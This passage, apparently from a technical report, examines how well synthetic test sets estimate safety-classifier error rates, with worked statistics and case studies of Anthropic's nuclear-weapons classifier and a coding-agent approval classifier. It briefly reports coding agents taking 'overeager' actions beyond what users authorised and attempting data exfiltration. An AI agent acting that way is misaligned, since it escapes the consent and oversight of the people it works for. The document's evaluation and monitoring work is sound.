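2. Choose a target. For a subgroup, fix x_c, for instance to women over 75. For a shifted population, choose a new distribution p_s(x_c), where s is the size of the shift, and draw values from it.
3. Generate the other features and the label for each value of x_c. The synthetic records then follow the distribution p_s(x_c) × p(x_r | x_c).
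4. Run the classifier on the synthetic records and calculate its accuracy, A. For shifts, repeat steps 2 to 4 with other values of s to see how quickly performance falls.
5. Repeat everything with K generators that start from different random settings. The estimate is the mean of the K accuracies, and the interval is that mean plus or minus two standard deviations.

The new distribution in step 2 can be a guess or come from partial knowledge of the target. In one experiment, van Breugel and colleagues trained the generator on American cancer patients, took the distribution of a few features from British patients, and generated the rest.

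The method assumes that p(x_r | x_c) stays fixed. In the cancer example, this means a British patient has to resemble an American patient with the same values of the chosen features. Label shift (where x_c is the label alone) and covariate shift (where x_c is every feature except the label) are both special cases. If the relation between the features and the label changes, as in concept shift, the method still produces labels by the old rule.

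The generator produces these labels along with the features, using the pattern it found in the real test set, and no one judges them. If that set contains eight harmful records, the generator has only eight examples of harm to learn from, and van Breugel and colleagues accept that the method can fail when there are only a handful of samples. The interval gives limited protection against this because all K generators learn from the same records. Their estimates can be close together even for a kind of harm missing from those records.

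They chose tabular data partly because its features have names. A chat message has no column for "veiled" or "written by a teenager", so anyone applying the method to text must first tag the messages and then rely on the tags being accurate.

### Simulating users

A simulator can produce a whole conversation. The developer gives a language model a role, such as a customer who wants a refund or a teenager trying to buy a knife without identification, and lets it talk to the system under test for several turns. The conversation is labeled according to the role, but in a long conversation that label may be wrong, because the simulated teenager may give up before asking for anything harmful.

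Simulators are the obvious way to generate multi-turn conversations, but the simulated users are often too easy to deal with. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), they volunteer all the relevant information at the start, cooperate when the system makes mistakes and never get really annoyed. AI agents completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), by contrast, simulated and human users took similar numbers of turns and wrote similar numbers of words, but 39.2% of the simulated users' turns contained a politeness marker such as "please", about twice the human share.

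Better instructions may not be enough to make simulated users realistic. *AutoSim* tried a plain request to be terse, an automatic loop that revised the prompt, and examples of real messages. In each case, a classifier could still tell the simulated sessions from the real ones, with an AUC of at least 0.85. Changing the model's weights did close the gap between simulated and real sessions. Prompting looks a little more promising in *Lost in Simulation*, which reports that telling simulated users to be less polite partly corrected the results for some groups.

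### Rewriting real messages

If privacy is the only obstacle to using real traffic, a developer can have a model replace the names, places and other identifying details in it. This comes closest to the deployment population, because real people chose the subjects. A reviewer who read the original can supply the label, but somebody should check it again after the rewriting, because a threat against a named neighbour may no longer read as a threat when the neighbour has become "a person".

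*Safe for Whom?* (2025) collected about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and finance, kept those that asked for advice, and used GPT-4o to turn them into questions that anyone could ask "regardless of specific circumstances". This suited the study, which was designed to add user details back in a controlled way. As a sample of what people write, though, the questions lack the circumstances that often determine whether a request is harmful.

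A worse problem for estimating the FNR is that someone must find a harmful message before rewriting it, and the easiest ones to find are those the current classifier flagged. A test set made from flagged messages leaves out the harmful messages the classifier missed, so its measured FNR would be about zero unless the rewriting changed the scores.

Developers can also skip the rewriting and keep the test inside the company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which covers a safety filter in production, builds its test sets for new threats from real traffic. Staff write a few benign cases when the traffic doesn't contain enough.

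### The usual omissions

#### Ambiguous cases

Builders of test sets often remove ambiguous cases on purpose, because people disagree on the label. HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how its creators filtered out "dual-intent" behaviours, which have a plausible benign use. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used GPT-4o to sort prompts from another collection into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, then sampled only from the harmful group to get "unambiguously harmful" prompts. When the researchers checked 100 of the model's decisions by hand, they agreed with 78.

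*PersonaHate* (2026) shows how much less reliable automated labels are on ambiguous items. Its pipeline writes hate speech in the voice of personas drawn from real posts, and six automated judges label the results. Three people then labelled 400 of the items. The judges' label matched the human majority on 87.0% of items overall, with a 98.2% match on the 281 items where all three people agreed and only about 61% on the other 119. A developer who keeps only the items that everyone agrees on gets very reliable labels, but the resulting FNR doesn't cover the remaining items, which are about 30% of the total.

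Anthropic found the same problem after deploying its nuclear classifier. Its synthetic prompts had been clearly harmful or clearly benign, but real conversations were often ambiguous.

#### Long inputs

HarmBench's direct requests average about 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest has 39. *SafetyFlow* gives an average length of about 20 characters, though the unit may be words. Prompts this short don't test whether a classifier detects one harmful paragraph in a pasted report or a harmful request spread over ten messages.

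Generated search queries, by contrast, are longer than real ones. The Warsaw students' queries averaged 6.8 words and the generator's 15.7. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a mean of 7 words for real queries to the Danish National Encyclopedia and 10 to 20 for synthetic ones. Synthetic text can therefore be too short or too long, depending on the instructions and the generator's tendencies, and it lacks both very short and very long examples.

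#### Ordinary clutter

Real messages contain typing errors, half-sentences, and requests that make no sense without details the writer forgot to mention. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a family of safety classifiers, describes freely generated prompts as "lexically clean and stylistically uniform" and warns that this inflates a classifier's apparent accuracy. The developers model the style of their synthetic prompts on real collections instead. In Warsaw, the annotators could not match 49% of the students' questions to any page, because the questions were vague or depended on live data or personal details. Every generated question had a matching page, because the generator had started from the pages.

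Asking a model for messier text only partly helps. When Hussain and Nielbo had a model cut the generated queries down to keywords, the results were shorter but still used a richer vocabulary than real queries. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) suggests running a grammar checker over real and simulated messages and comparing the number of errors, which is at least an easy way to find out how clean the synthetic text is.

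Stronger models do not necessarily write more varied test questions. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), GPT-4.1's questions were clear and correct but less varied than most other models' questions. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini produced one test so easy that every model scored near 100%. These results fit Gill and colleagues' finding that valid reading comprehension items were also easier.

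#### Other languages

There is less evidence on languages, and it consists mostly of what developers do to avoid the problem. The usual shortcut is to translate English prompts, which tests whether the classifier understands, say, Hindi, but only on things that English speakers ask. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that some developers treat a foreign language as an attacker's disguise, and so translate only the harmful prompts. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat Hindi itself as a sign of harm. It would still score well on a test set built the same way, because flagging everything in Hindi would give an FNR of zero and the set would contain no benign Hindi messages to reveal the false positives. The HaloGuard developers included both harmful and benign examples in all 46 of their languages.

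Usage varies even within one language. In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns and the human users in 9.8%, but the Nigerian participants did so in 4.3%.

#### Current events

A generator can't write about events after its training unless it is given the information. Anthropic's nuclear classifier wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. New harms can also appear after a generator's training. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* covers six new threats, three of which had no public benchmark. Generators can also miss topics unrelated to the news. Questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5% of the Warsaw students' questions, but the generator wrote none.

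#### Labels that nobody checked

If a developer asks a model for a toxic message and labels the result "toxic", the label is correct only if the model followed the instruction. It may have written something milder, or a message that quotes abuse to condemn it. For *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), a Portuguese collection, three annotators labelled 5,208 generated sentences without seeing the intended labels, and changed about 6% of the toxicity labels.

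A 6% label error rate is good for generated text, but it can badly distort a low FNR. Suppose 6 of 100 "harmful" messages are really benign, and the classifier correctly lets them through. If it also misses 10% of the 94 harmful ones, its measured FNR is 15.4%, about one and a half times the true rate.

Checking the labels with a second model introduces that model's own errors. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that a GPT-5-mini judge disagreed with human labels on 13.6% of an existing set of generated texts. In 748 of the 1,066 disagreements, the judge called a text hateful that people had called not hateful. A classifier that agreed with the humans about those texts would appear to miss 748 hateful messages if it were scored against the judge's labels.

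Checking only the apparent misses is no better. The HaloGuard developers reviewed their classifier's failures on public benchmarks and concluded that most of the harmful prompts it seemed to have missed were mislabelled. They may be right, but reviewing only these prompts can only lower the FNR, because it leaves out the prompts labelled benign that the classifier let through, some of which may be harmful. The ToxSyn-PT annotators avoided this problem by labelling a sample drawn from every category, regardless of any classifier's output.

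## How well do results on synthetic data predict results on real data?

The direct way to check whether a synthetic test set predicts results on real data is to run the same classifiers on both and compare the results. Correct labels and natural wording make the set more believable, but they are indirect evidence. Much of the evidence from such comparisons comes from work outside safety, on medical records, chest scans, face recognition and reading tests.

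Results on synthetic and real data can agree in three ways. They may rank several classifiers in the same order. They may agree on a classifier's AUC, which measures how well it separates harmful from benign items across all thresholds. Or they may agree on an error rate, such as the FNR, at the threshold the operator uses.

Synthetic data can rank classifiers correctly, or give the right AUC, and still give the wrong error rates. If three classifiers have FNRs of 10%, 20% and 30% on real messages and 2%, 5% and 9% on synthetic ones, the ranking is correct but every FNR is far too low. If every synthetic message, harmful or benign, scores 0.2 lower than a comparable real one, the AUC stays the same, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier misses synthetic harmful messages whose real counterparts score between 0.5 and 0.7. The ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two classifiers,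 but anyone who wants to know how many harmful messages get through needs the error rate.

### Ranking

In one study, Gill and colleagues found both good and bad agreement between how models ranked on human-written data and on generated data. They gave five language models the human-written and generated versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers, while DROP scores also give credit for partly correct ones.

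| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, the models ranked in the same order on the generated questions as on the human-written ones, though every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated ones. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last place to first, and Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between the two orders was −0.3, where 1 means identical orders, around 0 means unrelated ones and −1 means opposite ones. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests cannot reliably replace human-written ones even for comparing models. However, some of the change in order on CondaQA may be due to chance.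 The human-written CondaQA scores are consistent with a set of 116 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about four points, and only 11 points separate the best model from the worst.

Reviewers may not notice that generated questions are easier. When Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-processing researchers which items followed the guidelines better, the generated items came out ahead in five of six categories, mostly by small margins, probably because they were simpler and stuck more closely to the instructions. The same problem limits a more favourable result in *CHIMERA* (2026), where two language models rated mathematics and physics problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above those in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions. The judges came from the same two companies as the generators, and they rated the problems' quality, which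 doesn't show how often models could solve them.

Synthetic questions can also be harder than human ones. *YourBench* (2025) describes a system that wrote new questions from Wikipedia pages to imitate seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The new questions seemed harder than the originals, but the average scores gave the same ranking (ρ = 1.00). Over the 56 individual pairings of a model with a subject, ρ was only 0.30. A developer who wants to know how a classifier does on one kind of harm is closer to the second situation. (The study used eight models but gives seven data points for the perfect ranking, which matches the number of subjects, so it is not entirely clear what it ranked.)

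*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) compared generated and human questions about the same passages, 100 from each of twelve datasets. GPT-4.1, one of the generators, wrote clear but unvaried questions. A mixture of questions from several generators ranked the tested models much as the human questions did (ρ = 0.91). The linear correlation between the accuracies was weaker, at 0.74, and models did slightly better on the generated questions. For most of the datasets, however, a language model had reworded the human questions to make sense without the passage and had supplied the wrong answer options, which probably made the two sets more alike.

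Sorting user requests by intent is closer to what a safety classifier does. Maheshwari and colleagues tested six language models on 200 real requests from each of two datasets and on synthetic versions written by the same six models. On ATIS, which has 17 kinds of request about air travel, the averaged synthetic results ranked the models by recall in almost the same order as the real requests did (ρ = 0.89). But recall typically differed by about 22 percentage points (a mean squared difference of 0.05). On SNIPS, which has only seven kinds of request, ρ was 0.94 and the typical gap was below 7 points. With six models, a ρ of 0.94 means that two adjacent models in the ranking swapped places. For the harder task of finding names in political texts, ρ fell to 0.20 on one measure.

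#### Faces

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, with 24 models, 12 synthetic datasets and 7 real ones. The models had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. Each synthetic test had 3,000 matching pairs and 3,000 non-matching ones.

The two best synthetic datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average ρ of 0.87 with the real ones. ControlFace10k had −0.52 and SynMulti-PIE 0.03, although both were designed specifically for testing. A developer could not have picked the best dataset by realism alone. Datasets that were statistically very unlike real photographs did badly, but CemiFace ranked the models less well than Vec2Face, with an average ρ of 0.65, even though it was closer to real photographs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues could identify the good datasets only because they had real results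 to compare them with.

Agreement also weakened at strict thresholds. For Vec2Face, the linear correlation with real results was 0.98 at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, 0.92 at a threshold that wrongly accepts one non-matching pair in 1,000, and 0.81 at one that accepts none. For a weaker dataset, Langevin-DisCo, the three figures were 0.81, 0.19 and 0.07. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute this to an unnatural distribution of unusually similar pairs of different people. Small samples probably contribute too, because one in 1,000 is only three of the 3,000 non-matching pairs, and the strictest threshold depends on a single pair.

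This matters for a safety classifier that is allowed to flag only very few benign messages, since it also runs at a strict threshold. Its situation is harder in one respect, because a deployed classifier uses the same threshold on all data, while Borsukiewicz and colleagues set the threshold separately on each dataset.

### AUC and error rates on chest scans

*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* compares all the usual measures for one kind of classifier, which detects COVID-19 in slices of chest CT scans. The researchers trained it five times on real scans, then tested it on 16,761 real slices and 16,761 synthetic ones with the same mix of sex, age and diagnosis. The measures include F1, which combines precision and recall, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the classifier's decisions and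 the true labels.

| Measure | Real slices | Synthetic slices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.9996 | 0.9985 | −0.001 |
| Recall | 0.9935 | 0.9847 | −0.009 |
| Precision | 0.9903 | 0.9643 | −0.026 |
| F1 | 0.9919 | 0.9740 | −0.018 |
| MCC | 0.9838 | 0.9486 | −0.035 |

The researchers describe AUC and recall as "threshold-free" measures that barely changed, but recall depends on the threshold as much as precision does. Recall fell by less than one point, but this means the FNR rose from 0.65% to 1.53%, so the synthetic test would lead a hospital to expect more than twice as many missed cases. The FPR, calculated from accuracy, precision and recall, rose from roughly 0.3% to 1.2%. The AUC also looks steadier than it is because it started almost perfect. Its distance from a perfect score nearly quadrupled, from 0.0004 to 0.0015.

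At the standard threshold of 0.5, the study's text reports gaps of 0.025 for F1 and 0.047 for MCC, which are larger than those in its table. The study doesn't explain the difference, but the two sets of figures probably come from different data. Its list of datasets shows that the threshold experiment used a larger pair, with about 62,800 slices each.

In that experiment, lowering the threshold to 0.24, the best value on real validation data, cut the gaps to 0.013 and 0.026. A threshold of 0.09, chosen on the synthetic slices, cut them further, to 0.008 and 0.017. The researchers sensibly advise against choosing the threshold on synthetic data, because doing so adjusts the classifier to that data and hides part of the error that the comparison is supposed to reveal.

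Agreement might be worse on new patients, because the generator was trained on about 72% of the 87,798 slices from which the real test sets were drawn.

### Small subgroups

Synthetic data is most likely to beat real data when there are very few real cases. Van Breugel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 3S Testing, their method for generating extra records from a real test set. They had about 2,100 real test records and used about 19,600 others to establish the classifier's true accuracy. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, accuracy estimates were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points with synthetic records and 20.3 with the real test records alone.

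The second figure is surprisingly high. Van Breugel and colleagues counted only groups with at least 100 real records. With 100 records, chance alone would put an accuracy estimate off by at most about 4 points on average. They do not explain the rest of the error, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Van Breugel and colleagues report that generating synthetic records brings no improvement for a subgroup that already has plenty of real ones. For subgroups with fewer than ten real records, the estimates were still good, but the intervals around them were 10 to 20 points wide, and the researchers recommend collecting more data.

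The accuracy of synthetic estimates depends heavily on the generator. With CTGAN, the study's usual generator, the error was 3 points or less for four of five racial groups but 17.6 points for the other, which made up 9% of the records. Counting the classifier's mistakes on that group's roughly 190 real records, in a test set of 2,100, would be off by more than 7 points only about one time in twenty. Two other generators were off by at least 16 points for every group. A measure of the distance between generated and held-out real records correctly identified CTGAN as the best of the three. But the measure covers the whole dataset, so it did not reveal CTGAN's large error for the one group.

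The chest-scan study compared estimates for small subgroups in a similar way. The researchers treated results on 71,037 real slices as the truth, and checked how closely a synthetic set of the same size and a small real set of 16,761 slices matched them. They divided patients by sex and age, then sorted the subgroups by how many slices each had in the small real set. The average errors in MCC were:

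| Slices in the small real set | Error of the synthetic estimate | Error of the small real estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

So the synthetic slices gave the better estimate for small subgroups and the worse estimate for large ones. The small set had only 187 patients, with about 90 slices each, so the limit of 1,500 slices represents about 17 people. Those slices carry much less information than 1,500 independent scans would.

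The researchers explain why real data should do better in the larger subgroups, but not why the synthetic estimate's own error more than doubled there. The crossover at 1,500 may therefore be specific to this generator, and they recommend measuring it again for any other one.

The synthetic set also ranked the subgroups by MCC and by recall exactly as the large real set did, while the small real set's rankings had a ρ of only 0.61 and 0.68. This is encouraging for finding the groups a classifier serves worst, although the ranking covered only seven subgroups. The generator was poor at following instructions about age. A separate classifier recognised the intended age group in 37% of the synthetic slices, against 20% for guessing, so many slices labelled "under 20" may not have looked like scans of young people. The researchers leave to later work the question of whether the synthetic set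 would rank different classifiers correctly.

### Shifted populations

A developer may have real data from one population and need results for another. In the experiment that built British patients from a few known features, van Breugel and colleagues trained classifiers to predict deaths among American prostate cancer patients, then estimated how accurate they would be on British ones. Averaged over several types of classifier, the errors in estimated accuracy were:

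| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 3S Testing | 2.3 |
| American test data, unadjusted | 25.8 |
| American test data, resampled to match the British features | 18.0 |
| Three methods that used unlabelled British records | 20.1 to 24.9 |

3S Testing also ranked the classifiers correctly for British patients, but the unadjusted and resampled American data did not. The method still needed some information about the new population. When van Breugel and colleagues supplied only one British feature, the estimate was poor because the remaining differences between the countries were too large, but it improved as they added more features.

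The experiment also did not test how well the method works when the class mix changes, which would matter in deployment. Most patients in both countries survived, but van Breugel and colleagues selected equal numbers of survivors and deaths from each, so the true class mix was the same in both populations.

In a second experiment, on Covid-19 patients from the south and north of Brazil, 3S Testing had an average error of 4.5 points, compared with 22.6 for unadjusted southern data. For a neural network, however, 3S Testing was off by 17.8 points, while one of the methods that used unlabelled northern records was off by 3.3. All these figures are for accuracy, so they don't show how well the method would estimate an FNR.

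### Real and synthetic misses by a safety classifier

Anthropic has published an FNR on synthetic cases and another on real ones for the same safety classifier, which decides whether a coding agent's action may go ahead without the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives these results:

| Test set | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside the organisation (exfiltration) | 1,000 | FNR 5.7% |
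| Real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | FNR 17% |
| Real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees | 10,000 | FPR 0.4% |

The 17% is presumably 9 misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. For 57 misses out of 1,000, the interval is about 4% to 7%. The intervals do not overlap, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

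However, the two sets contain different kinds of harm, so the results don't show that synthetic testing understated the FNR by a factor of three. The synthetic cases are attempts to leak data, while harm in the real ones depends mostly on consent. Deleting a file, for example, may be harmless if the user asked for it and harmful otherwise. The classifier might still miss 17% of overeager actions and 5.7% of exfiltration attempts if both sets were real or both were synthetic. To isolate the effect of using synthetic cases, Anthropic would have to compare real and synthetic examples of the same harm.

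The 17% is also an uncertain estimate of the FNR in deployment. The 52 actions were ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic had used this set while tuning the classifier, which would tend to make the measured FNR too low. A larger sample would not remove either problem, but it would reduce the effect of chance. With an FNR near 17%, about 220 real cases would narrow the interval to roughly 5 percentage points either side.

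## Which error figures change when a test set has too few benign cases?

A shortage of benign cases leaves the FNR unchanged, because the FNR is calculated only from harmful cases. The shortage does change the FOR, precision, accuracy and the number of misses per item, which depend on the test set's mix of harmful and benign cases. This is exactly true if the threshold stays fixed, the labels are correct, and the cases in each class represent those in deployment.

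The classifier that missed 10 of 50 harmful messages and flagged 38 of 950 benign ones shows how large the effect can be. The middle column below gives its original results. The other two columns keep the same 50 harmful messages but use fewer or more benign ones of the same kinds.

| | 50 benign | 950 benign | 499,950 benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 5% | 0.01% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% | 20% |
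| FPR | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| FOR | 17.2% | 1.1% | 0.002% |
| Precision | 95.2% | 51.3% | 0.2% |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Misses per 1,000 items | 100 | 10 | 0.02 |

The ten misses are the same ten messages in every column. When there are few benign messages, the misses make up a larger share of what gets through, so the FOR is too high and the classifier looks worse than it is. Precision is also too high, because the classifier has had few chances to flag a benign message by mistake, and this makes it look better than it is.

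Accuracy can move in either direction. It is one minus the average of the two error rates, weighted by the size of each class:

Accuracy = 1 − [π FNR + (1 − π) FPR]

This classifier makes fewer errors on benign messages than on harmful ones, so removing benign messages lowers its accuracy. The same change would raise the accuracy of a classifier that flagged 30% of benign messages and missed 5% of harmful ones.

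### Where the FOR formula comes from

Take N items, of which a share π are harmful. There are πN harmful items, and the classifier lets πN × FNR of them through. There are (1 − π)N benign items, and it lets (1 − π)N × (1 − FPR) of those through. The FOR is the harmful part of what gets through divided by the whole. N cancels, which leaves the formula given earlier:

FOR = π FNR / [π FNR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)]

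Dividing the harmful part by the benign part instead gives the odds that an unflagged item is harmful:

FOR / (1 − FOR) = [π / (1 − π)] × [FNR / (1 − FPR)]

The first bracket describes the population and the second describes the classifier. If the odds of harm in the population fall by a factor of a thousand, the odds of harm among unflagged items fall by the same factor, even though the classifier has not improved.

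A program that flags nothing has an FNR of 100%, an FPR of zero and an FOR equal to the prevalence. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the program's vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.99% of the messages it lets through are harmless. An FOR therefore means little without the prevalence. When the harm is rare and the FPR is low, the FOR divided by the prevalence is roughly the FNR.

### How label errors bring the class mix back in

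If some labels are wrong, the measured FNR does depend on the number of benign cases. Suppose reviewers label every harmful message correctly but mislabel 1% of the benign ones as harmful. The classifier rightly lets nearly all of these mislabeled messages through, and each one it lets through counts as a missed case. With 50 benign messages, reviewers mislabel half a message on average, and the measured FNR rises from 20% to 20.8%. With 950, they mislabel 9.5, and the measured FNR is 32%. With 499,950, they mislabel about 5,000, and the measured FNR is 95%.

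So a developer who makes up a shortage of benign cases with thousands of cheaply labelled ones can spoil an FNR that was sound before. The simplest protection is to calculate the FNR only from harmful cases that somebody has checked, and to use the cheap benign ones only for the FPR. (The class mix also affects the FNR if the developer uses the test set to choose the threshold.)

### The nuclear-weapons classifier

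In August 2025, Anthropic announced the classifier for nuclear-weapons queries that it built with the NNSA and the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts in the 300-odd synthetic prompts described earlier, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Anthropic did not publish the class mix, but these percentages imply it. There were no false positives, so every error was a miss. Misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so harmful prompts made up 3.8/5.2, or about 73%, of the test. Because both percentages are rounded, the share could be anywhere from about 71% to 75%. A test of 300 prompts would have had roughly 220 harmful ones and 80 benign ones.

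The next table compares the test with a population in which one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. That prevalence is an assumption, because Anthropic says only that nuclear conversations are rare. Estimating how rare the harmful ones are is a separate problem. The right-hand column is also calculated, for now, as if the classifier never flags a benign conversation.

| | Synthetic test, 73% harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
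|---|---|---|
| FNR | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| FOR | about 12% | about 0.0005% |
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 99.9995% |
| Misses per million items | 38,000 | 5 |

In the test, about one in eight (12%) of the prompts that the classifier let through was a nuclear-weapons query. In the assumed population, the figure would be about one in 190,000 (0.0005%). A reader could think the classifier nearly useless after taking the first figure as a forecast, or nearly perfect after seeing only the second, but about five in every hundred harmful conversations would get through in both cases.

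The 5.2% miss rate corresponds to about 12 misses in 230 harmful prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. The shortage of benign prompts doesn't directly affect that interval, but in a test of fixed size, having fewer benign prompts narrows it by leaving room for more harmful ones.

Most readers of the announcement saw the accuracy figure, which depends on the class mix. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the short version for a general audience, and FedScoop's article both give the 96% accuracy and no other result. A program that flagged every prompt in the test would have been 73% accurate, and one that flagged none would have been 27% accurate.

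Even reporters who had both error rates could mix them up. Axios corrected *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* to say that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign, not 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a false negative rate of 5.2% means about five missed harmful conversations per million conversations, whereas a false positive rate of 5.2% would mean about 52,000 false alarms.

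### What no false positives in 80 cases can establish

The classifier flagged none of the roughly 80 benign prompts, but that sample is too small to support Anthropic's conclusion that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

If the true FPR is f and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no false positives among n benign prompts is (1 − f)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

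upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

For n = 80, the bound is 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of such prompts would still make no errors on this test one time in twenty. The bound is not an estimate of the FPR, which could well be far lower.

When harmful conversations are rare, a classifier with a false positive rate between zero and 3.7% could be either excellent or unworkable. The figures below are the expected number of flags in a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, at a detection rate of 94.8%.

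| True FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Chance of no false positives in 80 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 92% |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | 0.3% | 5% |

Even an FPR of 0.1% would lower precision to about 9%, and the test results would probably have been the same. At an FPR of 3.7%, accuracy in deployment would be 96.3%, almost the published figure, but nearly every error would be a false alarm rather than a miss.

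The table applies one FPR to all benign traffic, which probably overstates the number of false positives. The NNSA's indicators separate weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine and policy, so the benign test prompts were probably about those subjects. Most chatbot conversations are about something else, and the classifier should almost never flag them. If one benign conversation in 100 touched on nuclear subjects, and the classifier flagged 3.7% of those and no other benign conversations, the overall FPR would be 0.037% and precision about 20%. If the classifier sees only conversations that an earlier filter has marked as nuclear-related, both the FPR and the prevalence will be higher than in traffic as a whole.

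The upper bound may also be too low. The prompts were expanded from the NNSA's examples, so they were probably not independent. If the 80 benign prompts carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the upper bound would be 14%. Anthropic also does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If it reused prompts that had guided its refinements, the lack of false positives is weaker evidence. Axios reports that Anthropic also used synthetic prompts to train the classifier, but Anthropic's own account mentions them only for testing.

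More benign cases would have resolved much of this uncertainty. With no false positives in 3,000 independent benign prompts, the upper bound on the false positive rate would be 0.1%. Anthropic would have needed about 32,000 such prompts with no false positives to be confident that at least half of the flags were correct at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. Writing that many varied prompts is hard, but real traffic is almost all benign and can supply them wherever privacy rules let someone review the flags. Anthropic used real actions in this way to measure the false positive rate of its coding-agent classifier.

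### What happened when the classifier met real traffic

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. In the conversations about the Middle East mentioned earlier, the classifier then produced false positives that the test had not found. These are consistent with the test result of zero in 80, but they show that the FPR in use was above zero.

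Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second system, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context let the system correctly identify the conversations as harmless talk about current events. A hundred similar questions about a country's nuclear programme in the week of a news story look like readers following the news, even though any one of them may look suspicious on its own.

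A second stage like this can greatly raise precision, but it cannot lower the FNR, because it reviews only the conversations that the classifier flagged. It may even raise the FNR slightly by clearing some correct flags. Suppose the classifier has an FPR of 0.1%, and the second stage clears 95% of the false alarms and 2% of the correct flags. Precision rises from 9% to 65%, and the combined FNR rises from 5.2% to 7.1%. Anthropic has not published the corresponding rates for its system.

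The evidence on detection in deployment comes from an unplanned test. Anthropic's red team, which attacks the company's systems to find their weaknesses, was running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. The testers did not know the classifier was running, so they could not have adjusted their wording to suit or evade it. This makes the test a better check than another batch of prompts from the same generator.

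It is still limited evidence. Anthropic does not say how many queries there were. The upper bound for no observed errors applies to misses as well as false positives, so even if the classifier caught 20 out of 20, its FNR on such queries could be as high as 14%. People paid to write concerning prompts may also be more direct than someone who hopes to go unnoticed.

Anthropic says the classifier has worked well in deployment, but it has published no deployment FNR. The red-team result and the other concerning conversations the classifier caught are all true positives, and calculating an FNR also requires a count of the harmful conversations it missed. The share of harmful conversations the whole safeguard misses also depends on how much traffic the classifier monitors, which Anthropic does not disclose. If it saw a random 10% of conversations and caught 94.8% of the harmful ones among them,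 about 90.5% of all harmful conversations would go unflagged.

Further results checked by the NNSA may be slow to come. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic in March 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

### Do the FNR and FPR survive a real change in prevalence?

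Applying the 5.2% from a test set that was 73% harmful to a population that is 0.01% harmful assumes that both contain the same kinds of harmful cases. A developer who changes only the mix of a test set can ensure this. Adding 2,000 benign prompts from the same source leaves the harmful ones unchanged, and the new benign prompts will have the same FPR, on average, as the old ones. But when prevalence changes in the real world, whatever caused the change may also alter what the cases in each class look like.

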